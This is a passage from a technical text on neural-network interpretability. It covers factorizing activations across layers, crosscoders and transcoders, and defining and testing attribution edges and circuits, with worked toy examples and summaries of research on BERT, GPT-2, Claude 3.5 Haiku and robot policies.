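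Factor 30 responds to the word "left". In layer 0, its strongest examples mix several senses, such as the left hand and having left home. By layer 2 most of them are the verb, and by layer 4 all of them are. Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts with hand-labelled parts of speech. They used a logistic regression to predict whether each "left" was a verb from the factor's layer 4 coefficient alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger.

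The result shows that one coefficient contains nearly all the information needed to separate the verb from the other uses. It does not show whether BERT's later layers use that coefficient, and a gap of 0.2 points on a single word does not make the factor a better tagger than BERT. The regression also learned its threshold from the human labels, so only the factor itself was unsupervised.

A second factor, number 35, responds to runs of adjectives, as in a review that calls an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". The pattern starts to appear at layer 4 and is reliable by layer 8. Yun and colleagues edited this sentence and recorded the coefficient at layer 8. It was 9.5 for the original, 9.2 with other favourable adjectives, 8.2 with unfavourable ones and 6.2 with neutral ones. An unrelated sentence with a quotation mark gave 0. A purely grammatical factor should not care much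 whether the adjectives are neutral, so this one may also respond to praise and blame. (One of the neutral replacements was "rock", which is hardly an adjective, and that could explain part of the drop.)

For other factors, they counted how many of the 200 strongest examples in each layer fit the pattern that the factor seemed to represent:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
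| Unit conversion in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A factor can have different meanings in different layers even when its direction is the same. The unit-conversion factor in the first row has the same direction in all four layers, but in layers 4 and 6 it responds to parentheses and other kinds of numbers, such as football scores. A description based on layer 10 would therefore be wrong for layer 4. Importance scores don't capture this difference because they measure only how strongly a factor responds.

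### Does a factor stay on for the same token?

Yun and colleagues infer from the smooth curves that a strong early feature persists while its weight gradually decays as other features join it. However, they choose the 1,000 largest coefficients separately in each layer, so the curve could be smooth even if the factor were active for one set of words in layer 3 and an entirely different set in layer 4.

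Lawson and colleagues looked at this more directly, though in other models. They trained one SAE on the residual streams of all layers, which is the SAE version of shared directions, mostly in the Pythia family of language models. Over 10 million tokens, features were active at many layers, but for a given token a feature was often active at only one, and that layer varied from token to token. For a typical feature, the variance of the layer at which it was active was about a hundred times larger over many tokens than for one token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and remain active for the rest of the network.

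One possible cause is that the stream's coordinates drift with depth. To test this, they first passed each layer's vectors through a "tuned lens", a linear map (plus a constant) trained to convert that layer's coordinates to the final layer's. This did not obviously spread activity over more layers. Another possible cause is the SAE itself, which kept only the 32 largest features for each vector in the main experiments. A feature could stay at the same strength in the stream but drop out of the top 32 because later layers had added stronger ones.

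In larger models, features were active over more layers, and the vectors in neighbouring layers are also more alike. The persistence that Yun and colleagues describe may therefore vary between models, so researchers should check it token by token before drawing one factor across several layers.

### Shared coefficients

The two layers of the example network from the previous section can share coefficients, but they cannot share directions because one has three neurons and the other has two. Stacking the neurons in the order (h₁, h₂, h₃, p, q) gives (2, 1, 0, 0, 1) for the input (1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 0, 1) for (0, 1), and (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) for (1, 1).

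Two factors no longer fit exactly, because the third set of activations is not the sum of the others. Three factors do:

| Factor | First-layer direction | Second-layer direction | Coefficients on the three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0, 0, 1 |

Factors 1 and 2 follow the two input numbers through both layers. Factor 3 has no first-layer part, so it marks something that first appears in the second layer. With only three inputs, the solution isn't unique, because three factors could copy the three columns. Adding the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) rules out every other exact solution with three factors, apart from rescaling and reordering.

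This factorization is a good description of which neurons are active together at different depths, but it describes the network's computation poorly. Factor 1 contains both h₁ and q, which suggests that h₁ contributes to q. But q = ReLU(h₂), so setting h₁ to zero would not change q. On all five inputs, the third coefficient equals ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1), where c₁ and c₂ are the first two coefficients. The factorization does not include this formula, so a reader would have to find it separately.

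Sharing can also create agreement between layers. Factors 1 and 2 have the same direction in the second layer, where the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical activations. The shared C still gives these inputs different coefficients, based entirely on the first layer. Researchers can detect this by holding each layer's directions fixed and solving for the coefficients from that layer alone. If the solution is far from the shared C, or many solutions fit equally well, the factor is not present in that layer in the form the joint fit implies.

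### What existing tools couple

Ecco's source code shows that it shares coefficients across layers. It stacks the MLP neurons of every recorded layer into one list per token, clips the values, and runs a single NMF on the result, so each factor has one coefficient per token for all those layers. The interactive display plots these coefficients along the text but does not show how much each layer contributes. A user could recover that by splitting the fitted directions into one block per layer.

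Users who want to analyze only part of the network should set both the first and the last layer, because the published code takes the default for the last layer from the wrong dimension of the array, using the number of texts instead of the number of layers. Also, factors fitted to a short text describe that text and may not recur in others. For example, a text of 20 tokens gives a matrix with 20 columns, so the default of 10 factors leaves an average of two tokens per factor.

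*A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* includes the input images in the factorization too. Its network classifies handwritten digits with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. If X holds the pixels, the method minimizes

‖X − PC‖² + ‖A₁ − D₁C‖² + ‖A₂ − D₂C‖²,

with every entry of P, D₁, D₂ and C non-negative. The only shared matrix is C, which holds the coefficients of each image. A factor therefore has a picture (a column of P) and a set of neurons in each layer. The update for C is Lee and Seung's, with numerator and denominator summed over the three terms:

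C ← C · (PᵀX + D₁ᵀA₁ + D₂ᵀA₂) / (PᵀPC + D₁ᵀD₁C + D₂ᵀD₂C),

where the multiplication and division are entry by entry. A layer with more neurons or larger activations contributes more to both sums and so has more influence on the factors, unless researchers rescale the layers first.

The main experiment trained the network on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, which gave accuracies of 83%, 89%, 93% and 95%. The less trained networks had lower reconstruction error for any number of factors from 10 to 50. The paper concludes that poorly trained networks use fewer distinct patterns. That may be right, but smaller activations would also lower the error. Another network saw the digits one class at a time and recognized little except 9. Its last-layer neurons that were active for 9 were also active for 1 and 6. The paper describes this work as very preliminary.

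The method finds correlations between layers, not causal effects. A follow-up, *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, keeps the same design and lets researchers leave layers out. If they leave out a layer between two others, any causal link between those two would run through neurons that the factorization doesn't include.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is the SAE counterpart of shared coefficients. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in a research note that they describe as preliminary. Its encoder combines the activations a_ℓ of all layers into one list of non-negative feature values,

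f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_ℓ a_ℓ + b),

and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer as D_ℓ f plus a constant. Here f corresponds to a column of C. Unlike NMF, a crosscoder learns an encoder, usually has many more features than a layer has neurons, and pays a penalty for every feature it uses.

Lindsey and colleagues contrast crosscoders with the method of Yun and colleagues, which uses one dictionary for all layers. With a single dictionary, two layers share a feature if they represent it by the same direction, whereas in a crosscoder they share it if it is active on the same inputs, and its direction can change from layer to layer.

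In an 18-layer language model, the directions of most crosscoder features were much more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. A shared-directions method would represent a drifting feature as one factor that fades while another grows. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a considerably lower evaluation loss than 18 separate SAEs, which suggests that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. However, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

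The length of a feature's direction in each layer can be a misleading measure of where the feature is. *fmxcoders*, a paper on a modified crosscoder, found that in standard crosscoders these lengths are spread evenly over the layers, while only one or two layers on average determine whether a feature is active. The same could happen with the blocks D_ℓ of a stacked NMF, and solving for the coefficients one layer at a time would be a reasonable check there too.

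*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable check on SAEs that share features among four language models. It measures how well a feature's values in one model correlate with its values in another. An earlier method, SPARC, had the highest correlations when all four models jointly chose the active features. When each model chose alone, SPARC fell behind the paper's method, so part of its apparent agreement had come from the joint choice.

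Crosscoders can also be unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B and found that only 3–4% of the 50 leading features recurred across random starts. A single direction accounted for 93–94% of the variance in two of the three Pythia-1.4B layers examined. When this direction bypassed the crosscoder, 83–93% of the leading features recurred. Rescaling the inputs was much less effective. Such a direction would also dominate semi-NMF on pooled layers, because semi-NMF minimizes squared error, so it makes sense to check for one before pooling.

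### Factors shared between checkpoints

The matrices that share a factorization can also come from the same layer of one network at two stages of training. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this for robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies tended to ignore changes to the instruction. In one simulated test, a policy called π0.5 went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5% of trials and for the newly requested object in 13%.

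To see how fine-tuning had changed the network, Jiang and colleagues combined ten scenes with six target objects each, giving 60 instructions. They averaged the hidden activations over the words of each instruction, in the base model and in the fine-tuned one, and fitted

[A_base A_tuned] ≈ D [C_base C_tuned]

by semi-NMF with 12 factors. They repeated the fit separately at each layer. The directions are thus common to the two checkpoints, and a factor at one layer has no counterpart at the next.

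They then measured how much of the variation in each factor's coefficients depended on the scene and how much on the target. The target's share is the variance that scene and target explain together, minus the variance that the scene explains alone. The scene's share is defined in the same way. At every layer they analysed from layer 2 onwards, fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the target's share for all 12 factors. A linear classifier could still identify the target almost perfectly, so fine-tuning had made the target information less prominent but had not removed it.

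Semi-NMF has many equally good solutions, so the individual factors may not mean much. A shift in all 12 at once is less likely to depend on which solution the algorithm found. The shift is consistent with robots that act on the scene instead of the instruction, but Jiang and colleagues state that it does not establish the cause, and nobody tested this by changing a factor and observing how the robot behaved.

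Checkpoints can share coefficients instead. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains crosscoders on several snapshots of a language model, which makes it possible to follow a feature through training even if its direction changes. Features that appear in only one of the models need extra checking. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret.

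### A factor that persists may only have been copied

Suppose a factor has a coefficient of 2 in both layers 3 and 4. If the factors describe a residual stream, the simplest explanation is that layer 4 did nothing to the factor, since the residual connection copies the whole vector forward by default. But the coefficients would also match if one part of layer 4 erased the factor and another part wrote it back.

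The appearance of a new factor is more informative, but it does not identify a cause either. Suppose the factors are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the residual stream goes from (2, 0) after layer 3 to (2, 2) after layer 4. The MLP in layer 4 may have detected the first factor and written the second in response, or an attention head may have copied the second from another token without using the first. The coefficients are the same in both cases. Removing the first factor after layer 3 would distinguish them, because the second would then be missing only if the MLP had produced it from the first.

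A factor's coefficient can fall to near zero even when nothing has removed the factor from the stream. For example, if the dictionary also contains (1, 1)/√2, sparse coding will describe (2, 2) with that direction alone, as in the previous section, and the first factor's coefficient will drop from 2 to roughly zero. BERT also rescales the vector after each addition, so a coefficient can shrink simply because other layers have added more.

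Ecco uses MLP neurons, which are not copied forward in this way. But the MLPs in layers 3 and 4 both receive the residual stream and may respond to the same information in it. Their neurons would then share a factor even if layer 4 did not use layer 3's output. Lindsey and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which two layers each compute part of one feature almost in parallel. They also note that a feature that grows over several layers could have been produced at one layer and amplified at the next.

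A change in a feature's direction is not a clear sign of computation either. Lindsey and colleagues compared features before and after an MLP and found many that appeared on both sides but whose directions were only weakly related. They suggest that the MLP changes the direction of these features without transforming them non-linearly.

A depth profile can still support a limited causal claim if the network's architecture rules out the alternatives. In layer 0, the "left" factor does not distinguish the verb from other uses of the word, but by layer 4 it does so almost perfectly. The word is the same in every case, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads at or before layer 4 must have contributed. The profile does not show which heads they were or which surrounding words they used.

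## Connecting factors in one layer to factors in the next

A factor's depth profile shows the layers in which it appears, but not what produced it. To find the cause, researchers need a way to measure how strongly each earlier factor affects each later one, and to trace the strong effects back to the input.

### Working backwards from an output

The trace usually starts at the end of the network, because most of what happens in the early layers has little to do with any particular output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a search of this kind for language models. Adapted to factors, it goes as follows:

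1. Run the network on one input and save the activations and coefficients of every layer.
2. Choose a target, such as an output score or a factor in a late layer.
3. Compute the edge to the target from every earlier factor, from the reconstruction error and from the bias.
4. Keep the N strongest edges and drop the rest.
5. Make each factor that remains a new target, and repeat until the paths reach the input.
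6. Record the total of the dropped edges, along with the contributions of the error and the bias.

The search can reach the same factor by several paths. Dunefsky and colleagues merge the paths into one graph, in which a factor's score is the sum over all distinct paths that start from it. They rank edges by signed value, so their search would tend to drop a strong inhibitor, which ranking by absolute value would keep.

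Scoring every factor once can also fail when two factors are redundant. Suppose a target equals 1 if either of two factors is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero and the search drops both. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) avoids this with a slower method, which it applies to directions in the network's weights. The method starts with every unit in place, removes the one whose removal does the least harm, scores the rest again, and stops when the next removal would push the error above a set limit. In the example, it would remove one of the two factors and keep the other, because removing the second would now change the result. The method might take about 5,000 evaluations for 100 factors, and the choice of which duplicate to keep is arbitrary.

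Researchers should report how well the network does with only the units they kept, whichever search they use. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports this for attention routes in three ten-layer transformers. The full networks answered 99.83% of held-out questions exactly, and the circuits alone answered 93.40%. The paper describes its method as a search for a sufficient circuit and doesn't claim that the circuit is unique or as small as possible.

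### Four definitions of an edge

Let a be the activations of one layer on one input. They are the sum of the factors and the reconstruction error e:

a = Σ_s c_s d_s + e,

where d_s is the direction of factor s and c_s is its coefficient. Take as the target a neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b, so that its activation is y(a) = ReLU(w·a + b). There are four common ways to define the edge from factor s to this neuron:

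| Edge | Formula | ReLU | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight product | c_s (w·d_s) | Left out | A separate term |
| Gradient times coefficient | c_s · ∂y/∂c_s | Slope of 1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not | Matters only for whether the neuron is active |
| Removal | y(a) − y(a − c_s d_s) | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| Addition to a baseline a₀ | y(a₀ + c_s d_s) − y(a₀) | Applies in full | Applies in full |

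The weight product has the advantage that w·d_s is the same for every input, so researchers can compute it once from the weights and directions. It describes the neuron's value before the ReLU, which is exactly

w·a + b = Σ_s c_s (w·d_s) + w·e + b.

The term w·e is the error's edge, and it can be large. On the input (1, −1), which the example's first-layer factors cannot fit exactly, the first factor has a coefficient of 0.8. Its edge to neuron q is therefore 0.8, but q is zero on this input. The error's edge to q is −0.8, which accounts for the difference. Because the error can be large, the removal formula subtracts a factor from the real activations instead of from the reconstruction. Subtracting from the reconstruction would also leave out the error, and the effect of that could be mistaken for the factor's effect.

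Transformers complicate this because they rescale the residual stream before each block. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the sum of a factor (3, 0) and a factor (0, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and the target is the first number, 0.6. If researchers hold the divisor at 5, the edges are 0.6 and 0. If they also differentiate through the divisor, the gradient edges become 0.384 and −0.384. These edges always cancel, because lengthening the whole vector leaves the normalized vector unchanged. Removal gives 0.6 for the first factor and −0.4 for the second, since taking the second away shortens the vector and raises the target to 1. Adding a factor to a baseline of zero isn't well defined, because a vector of length zero has no normalized version.

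Dunefsky and colleagues hold the divisor fixed and estimate it from the vector's length before and after normalization. This makes the edges add up, but ignores any effect a factor has by changing the scale of the others.

### Edges in the example network

On the input (1, 1), the example's first layer contains one unit of each factor, with directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The next layer computes p = ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 2) and q = ReLU(h₂), and both equal 2. With a baseline of zero, the edges are:

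| Edge | Each factor to p | Sum for p | Each factor to q | Sum for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight product | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times coefficient | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Removal | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Addition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All four definitions give each factor half of q. Their results for p differ, and no row adds up to the actual value of 2. In the first two rows, each factor gets 2, and the total is too high by 2 because it leaves out the bias of −2. In the third row, removing either factor lowers p from 2 to 0, so each gets credit for all of p. In the last row, either factor alone only brings the neuron up to its threshold, so neither gets any credit.

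The full trace also shows why a search needs to record the edges it drops. The output is p + q = 4. The weight products contribute 2 + 2 through p and 1 + 1 through q, and the bias contributes −2. A search that kept only the two strongest edges would find a total of 4 and appear to explain the output completely, but only because the two dropped edges contribute 2 in total, which happens to cancel the omitted bias of −2.

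### Why p needs a joint edge

The factors affect p only in combination, and a number for each factor separately can't express that. A joint edge measures what two factors do together beyond what each does alone:

J = y(both) − y(first only) − y(second only) + y(neither).

For p this is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, and for q it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The addition edges and the joint edge now add up to the right value for both neurons.

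Splitting the credit between the two factors would also give edges that sum to p. If we add the factors one at a time, the second gets all of p, and averaging over the two orders (the Shapley value) gives each factor 1. But a neuron that computed ½h₁ + ½h₃ would have exactly the same edges on this input, although it responds to either factor alone. The joint edge distinguishes the two neurons because it would be zero for the neuron that computes ½h₁ + ½h₃.

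The value of the joint edge depends on the baseline used for "neither." If the baseline is the average of the example's three inputs, each factor starts with a coefficient of 2/3 and p starts at 2/3. Raising one coefficient to 1 brings p to 4/3, and raising both brings it to 2. The joint edge is then zero, because both factors were partly present at the start and p was already above its threshold. Testing whether a neuron needs both factors requires a baseline that contains neither.

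A layer with 100 factors has 4,950 pairs, and some neurons may need three factors or more. One way to decide which factors to examine is to use the total Sobol index, which Fel and colleagues use to measure a factor's importance for an image classifier's output. They multiply every coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1 and observe how the output varies. A factor's index is the share of that variance that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were fixed. Each factor's index is 0.5 for q and 0.6 for p. The indices for p add up to 1.2 because both include the variance from the interaction. A total above 1 therefore indicates that some factors interact, but not which ones.

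An alternative for a single layer is to report the weight products together with the bias and the ReLU. The formula p = ReLU(2c₁ + 2c₂ − 2) contains all the information in the joint edge and also holds for other inputs. Such formulas become unwieldy over several layers because the ReLUs are nested.

### When a later factor comes from a least-squares fit

If the target is a factor instead of a neuron, its coefficient depends on the whole layer and on the other factors in the fit. Non-negative least squares sets some coefficients to zero. The rest are a linear function of the later layer's activations a′:

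c′ = (D₊ᵀD₊)⁻¹ D₊ᵀ a′,

where D₊ contains only the directions with positive coefficients. Each row of the matrix in front of a′ is a readout vector r, and the factor's coefficient is r·a′. If W holds the weights between the layers, the weight product is c_s rᵀWd_s, and the gradient edge is c_s rᵀGWd_s, where G is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one.

These formulas hold for small changes. A large change can bring a factor into the fit or push one out, so each removal or addition of a factor requires a new fit. Fel and colleagues point out that using the pseudo-inverse of all the directions at once would be wrong in general, because it ignores the non-negativity constraint. They instead obtain the slope of each coefficient from the conditions that the best fit must satisfy. They use the slopes to make heatmaps of the pixels that raise a factor, but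 the same slopes would give edges between factors.

In the example's second layer, the sign of an edge can depend on which factorization is chosen. The directions can be (1, t) and (0, 1) for any t from 0 to 1, with coefficients p and q − tp. On input (1, 1), the second coefficient is 2 − 2t. Removing a first-layer factor leaves (p, q) = (0, 1) and changes that coefficient to 1, so the edge is 1 − 2t. This is 1 at t = 0, zero at t = ½ and −1 at t = 1. Two researchers with equally accurate factorizations could therefore disagree about whether the earlier factor promotes or suppresses the later one. Removing the earlier factor lowers the network's output from 4 to 1 whatever the value of t, so edges to neurons or to the output are a useful check on edges between factors.

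### Links between groups in image classifiers

Researchers linked non-negative factors across layers in image networks well before they did anything similar in language models. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier in which each layer applies the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. They arranged a layer's activations for one image in a matrix of channels and positions, then factorized it by NMF. Each factor is a group of channels that are active at the same positions. They calculated the edge from a group to a class, or to something in a later layer, as the gradient times the activation.

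Factors found separately for each layer may not fit together, so the researchers also tried to make a layer's factors "compatible" with those of a later layer. They split each activation into several entries, one for each later factor, in proportion to the absolute value of its effect on that factor. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at two positions, and affects only the first later factor at one position and only the second at the other. The entries are then (4, 0) and (0, 4), and NMF tends to put the two uses of the channel in different factors. The researchers were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility.

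The groups apply to a single image, and Olah and colleagues advise against reusing them on another. They call their interfaces speculative, and support the edges with arguments and their own experience rather than interventions on the groups. They acknowledge that non-linear interactions could make credit depend on the order in which inputs arrive, but regard attribution between adjacent layers as safe because the mapping is essentially linear. This holds only before the ReLU, so credit for a neuron's value after the ReLU can still depend on order, as it does for p, even between adjacent layers.

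In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues split a factor into sub-factors at an earlier layer, but they link the two only by their occurrence in the same image crops. A sub-factor for grass could appear under a factor for dogs because the dogs were photographed on lawns.

Fel and colleagues tested the sub-factors on people. Participants saw five crops, one of which came from a different factor, and tried to pick the odd one out. The 37 non-experts were right 61% of the time for factors and 67% for sub-factors. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% and 75% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked which group a crop suited better, both audiences chose the sub-factor's group over the parent's about three times in four. Fel and colleagues also removed factors from the reconstructed activations. The class score fell faster when they removed factors in order of Sobol index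 than in order of an older gradient-based score. These tests are evidence that the sub-factors are coherent and that the Sobol index ranks factors by their effect on the output, but they don't measure a sub-factor's effect on its parent.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, add the missing weights, though their units are clusters and not non-negative factors. They use k-means to group image segments by their activations in each layer. For an earlier cluster, they train a linear classifier to separate its segments from random images, which gives a direction V. For each segment x in a later cluster with centre q, they compute whether a small step along V would bring the later activations closer to q. The edge is the share of segments for which it would:

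edge = (number of x for which the step reduces ‖f(x) − q‖) / (number of x),

where f(x) is the later layer's activation vector. (The sensitivity formula they print has the opposite sign from their explanation of it.) This edge measures how consistent an effect is and says nothing about its size. An effect that is tiny but always positive gets a 1, so in the example both factors would have the same edge to p as to q.

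In a graph for the class "tow truck", a cluster for wheels and one for asphalt both feed a later cluster for wheels on a road. To test such graphs, Kowal and colleagues first suppressed one random cluster at each of four layers, for 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, so the clusters do matter for the network's predictions.

Their test of the edges is weaker. They averaged the edges along all paths from each cluster to the class, then ran the clusters' segments through the network. Clusters with a higher average also had higher class scores. But averaging gives a path a positive strength even if one of its edges is zero. The class scores are also sums over segments, which could favour large clusters. A more direct test would be to suppress one cluster and check whether the later clusters change as its edges predict.

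### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In language models, the MLPs are the main obstacle to computing edges. The gradient of a later feature with respect to an earlier one passes through thousands of neurons whose slopes change with the input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text. An edge computed on that text does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

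Their solution is to replace each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but, instead of reconstructing its own input, receives the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec.

Training penalizes the sum of the feature activations z, so only a few features are active on each token. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The edge between features in two layers is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input. For a route through an attention head, the decoder vector first passes through the head's matrices W_V and W_O, and the edge is multiplied by the head's attention weight, which is treated as fixed.

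In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build on this method with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. When features replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of a set of test prompts, because errors build up from layer to layer.

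For a single prompt, they therefore fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values in the original run, and add back each layer's error as a constant. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The adjustments make the effects linear, so each feature's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges (plus any bias). The resulting attribution graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs.

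Such a graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these edges, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. For one prompt, 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, 55 nodes gave 0.70 and 27 nodes gave 0.58, where completeness is roughly the share of influence that comes from features and not from errors or pruned nodes.

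One of their graphs shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Some features represent the final digits and others the approximate size of the numbers, and the model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers set the features for a final 6 to the opposite of their usual values, the model answered 98, so the last digit had changed but the approximate size had not. The graph also contains a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Like p, this feature has to respond to two inputs together, but the graph gives it a separate edge from each, so a reader who saw only the edges might conclude that either number was enough.

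Ameisen and colleagues tested many edges at once by removing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the original and adjusted models, the two responded similarly one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but differed much more after several layers, so short paths are more trustworthy than long ones. The tests also held attention weights fixed, so they could not detect effects that work by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues consider their graphs essentially useless on prompts where such a change is the main step.

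The graph also omits inactive features. On the example network's input (1, 0), p is zero and would not appear, although the output is 1 partly because p is zero.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares circuit tracing with an earlier analysis of GPT-2 Small, which found neurons that help complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Those neurons promote different years depending on the starting year. The cross-layer transcoder also has features that promote large numbers, but several do so almost regardless of the starting year. One promotes years above about 60, whether the war began in 1711 or 1790. Another contributes only if the starting year is between 06 and 14. A graph for the 1711 prompt doesn't show this difference, which Goodfire found only by trying about a hundred other years.

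### Using factors as the nodes

Ameisen and colleagues note that their procedure also works with other units, even single neurons. Non-negative factors could replace transcoder features, but some steps would change.

The graph would be much smaller. Using 100 factors in each of 12 layers, the low end of what Shafran and colleagues tried per layer, would give 1,200 factors for each token position, compared with the 589,824 features in Goodfire's transcoder. Researchers could remove each factor in turn and measure the effects directly, with little need for pruning. But the error nodes would probably account for more of the influence, since a few hundred factors cannot describe everything a layer does on varied text.

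Factors would also lose the property that makes transcoder edges simple. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector and therefore a fixed rule for when it activates. A factor of MLP neurons has only a direction, and its coefficient comes from a fit. To follow such a factor d_s into the next MLP, multiply it by that layer's output matrix W_out to get its contribution to the residual stream, then by the next MLP's input matrix W_in. With the normalization divisor folded into W_in, the edge along this direct route is

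c_s rᵀG W_in W_out d_s,

where G now holds the slope of each neuron's activation function on this input. In models that multiply each neuron by a gating value, G would need an extra term for the gate. Because G and r both change from input to input, the edge no longer splits into an activation and a constant. The surname problem returns, and researchers would have to compute edges on many inputs to find out how general a connection is.

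Averaging helps only if it accounts for which factors are active together. Two factors can have a large weight product but never be active on the same input, so the connection between them has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues corrected for this problem in transcoder features by multiplying the weight product by E[c_s c_t]/E[c_t], where c_s and c_t are the activations of the earlier and later features and E is the average over many inputs. The same correction would work for factors. But if one factor reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction removes the edge between them.

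Sharing factors across layers makes the connections between them harder to measure. If layers share directions in the residual stream, copying alone gives every factor a strong edge to itself in the next layer. Researchers would need to separate this copy from the edges that matter, which pass through an attention head or an MLP. If layers share coefficients, the later layer has no separate coefficient for an intervention to change. Researchers would first have to solve for each layer's own coefficients, then measure how changing one layer's coefficients alters the next layer's.

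## Testing whether a traced path is the one the network uses

A chain of strong edges is only a hypothesis about how the network gets from input to output. It may be wrong because the edges rest on a linear approximation, or because the search missed another route with the same effect. Researchers test it by intervening on units both on and off the path and observing the effect on the output.

### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality

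Let U be the set of all units in the graph and S the set of units on the proposed path. Let m(S) be the network's output score when we keep the units in S and ablate the rest of U. Then m(U) is the score of the full network, and m(∅) is the baseline score with every unit in U ablated.

A path is sufficient if it works on its own. The usual measure is

F(S) = (m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(U) − m(∅)),

which is 1 if the path reproduces the full network's score and 0 if it does no better than the baseline. A path is necessary if the network fails without it:

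N(S) = (m(U) − m(U∖S)) / (m(U) − m(∅)).

Many papers call F "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs. A path can have F = 1 and still compute the output differently from the network.

On the input (1, 1), both first-layer factors of the example network have a coefficient of 1, and the output is 4. Suppose the path contains only the factor (2, 1, 0), and we ablate by setting coefficients to zero. Keeping only this factor gives p = 0, q = 1 and an output of 1. With both factors removed, the output is 0, so F = (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.25. Removing only this factor also gives an output of 1, so N = (4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. The factor is more necessary than sufficient because neuron p is active only when both factors are present.

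Completeness asks whether the path and the full network respond in the same way to the same damage. For every subset K of the path, we want

m(S∖K) ≈ m(U∖K).

The minimality test checks whether every unit on the path belongs there. For each unit v in S, there should be some set K ⊆ S∖{v} for which |m(S∖K) − m(S∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Both tests matter when units back each other up, as with the earlier target that equals 1 if either of two factors is present. When both are present, a path that includes only one has F = 1 but N = 0. It fails the completeness test because removing that factor lowers the path's output to 0 but leaves the network's at 1. Adding the other factor makes the path complete. Each factor also passes the minimality test, since removing it changes the path's output once K contains the other. A path of 20 units has about a million subsets, so researchers can usually check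 only a sample.

The language model GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". These heads take over when someone ablates the primary heads that supply the name. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of only 0.14 for the primary heads and 0.74 for the backups. They then repeated the measurement while holding random sets of later heads at their original values, so that those heads could not compensate. This raised the effect of the primary heads to 1.16, while that of the backups fell to 0.60. Researchers could hold later factors fixed in the same way, although the network may never produce the resulting mixture of old and new values on its own.

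### Zero, mean and resample ablation
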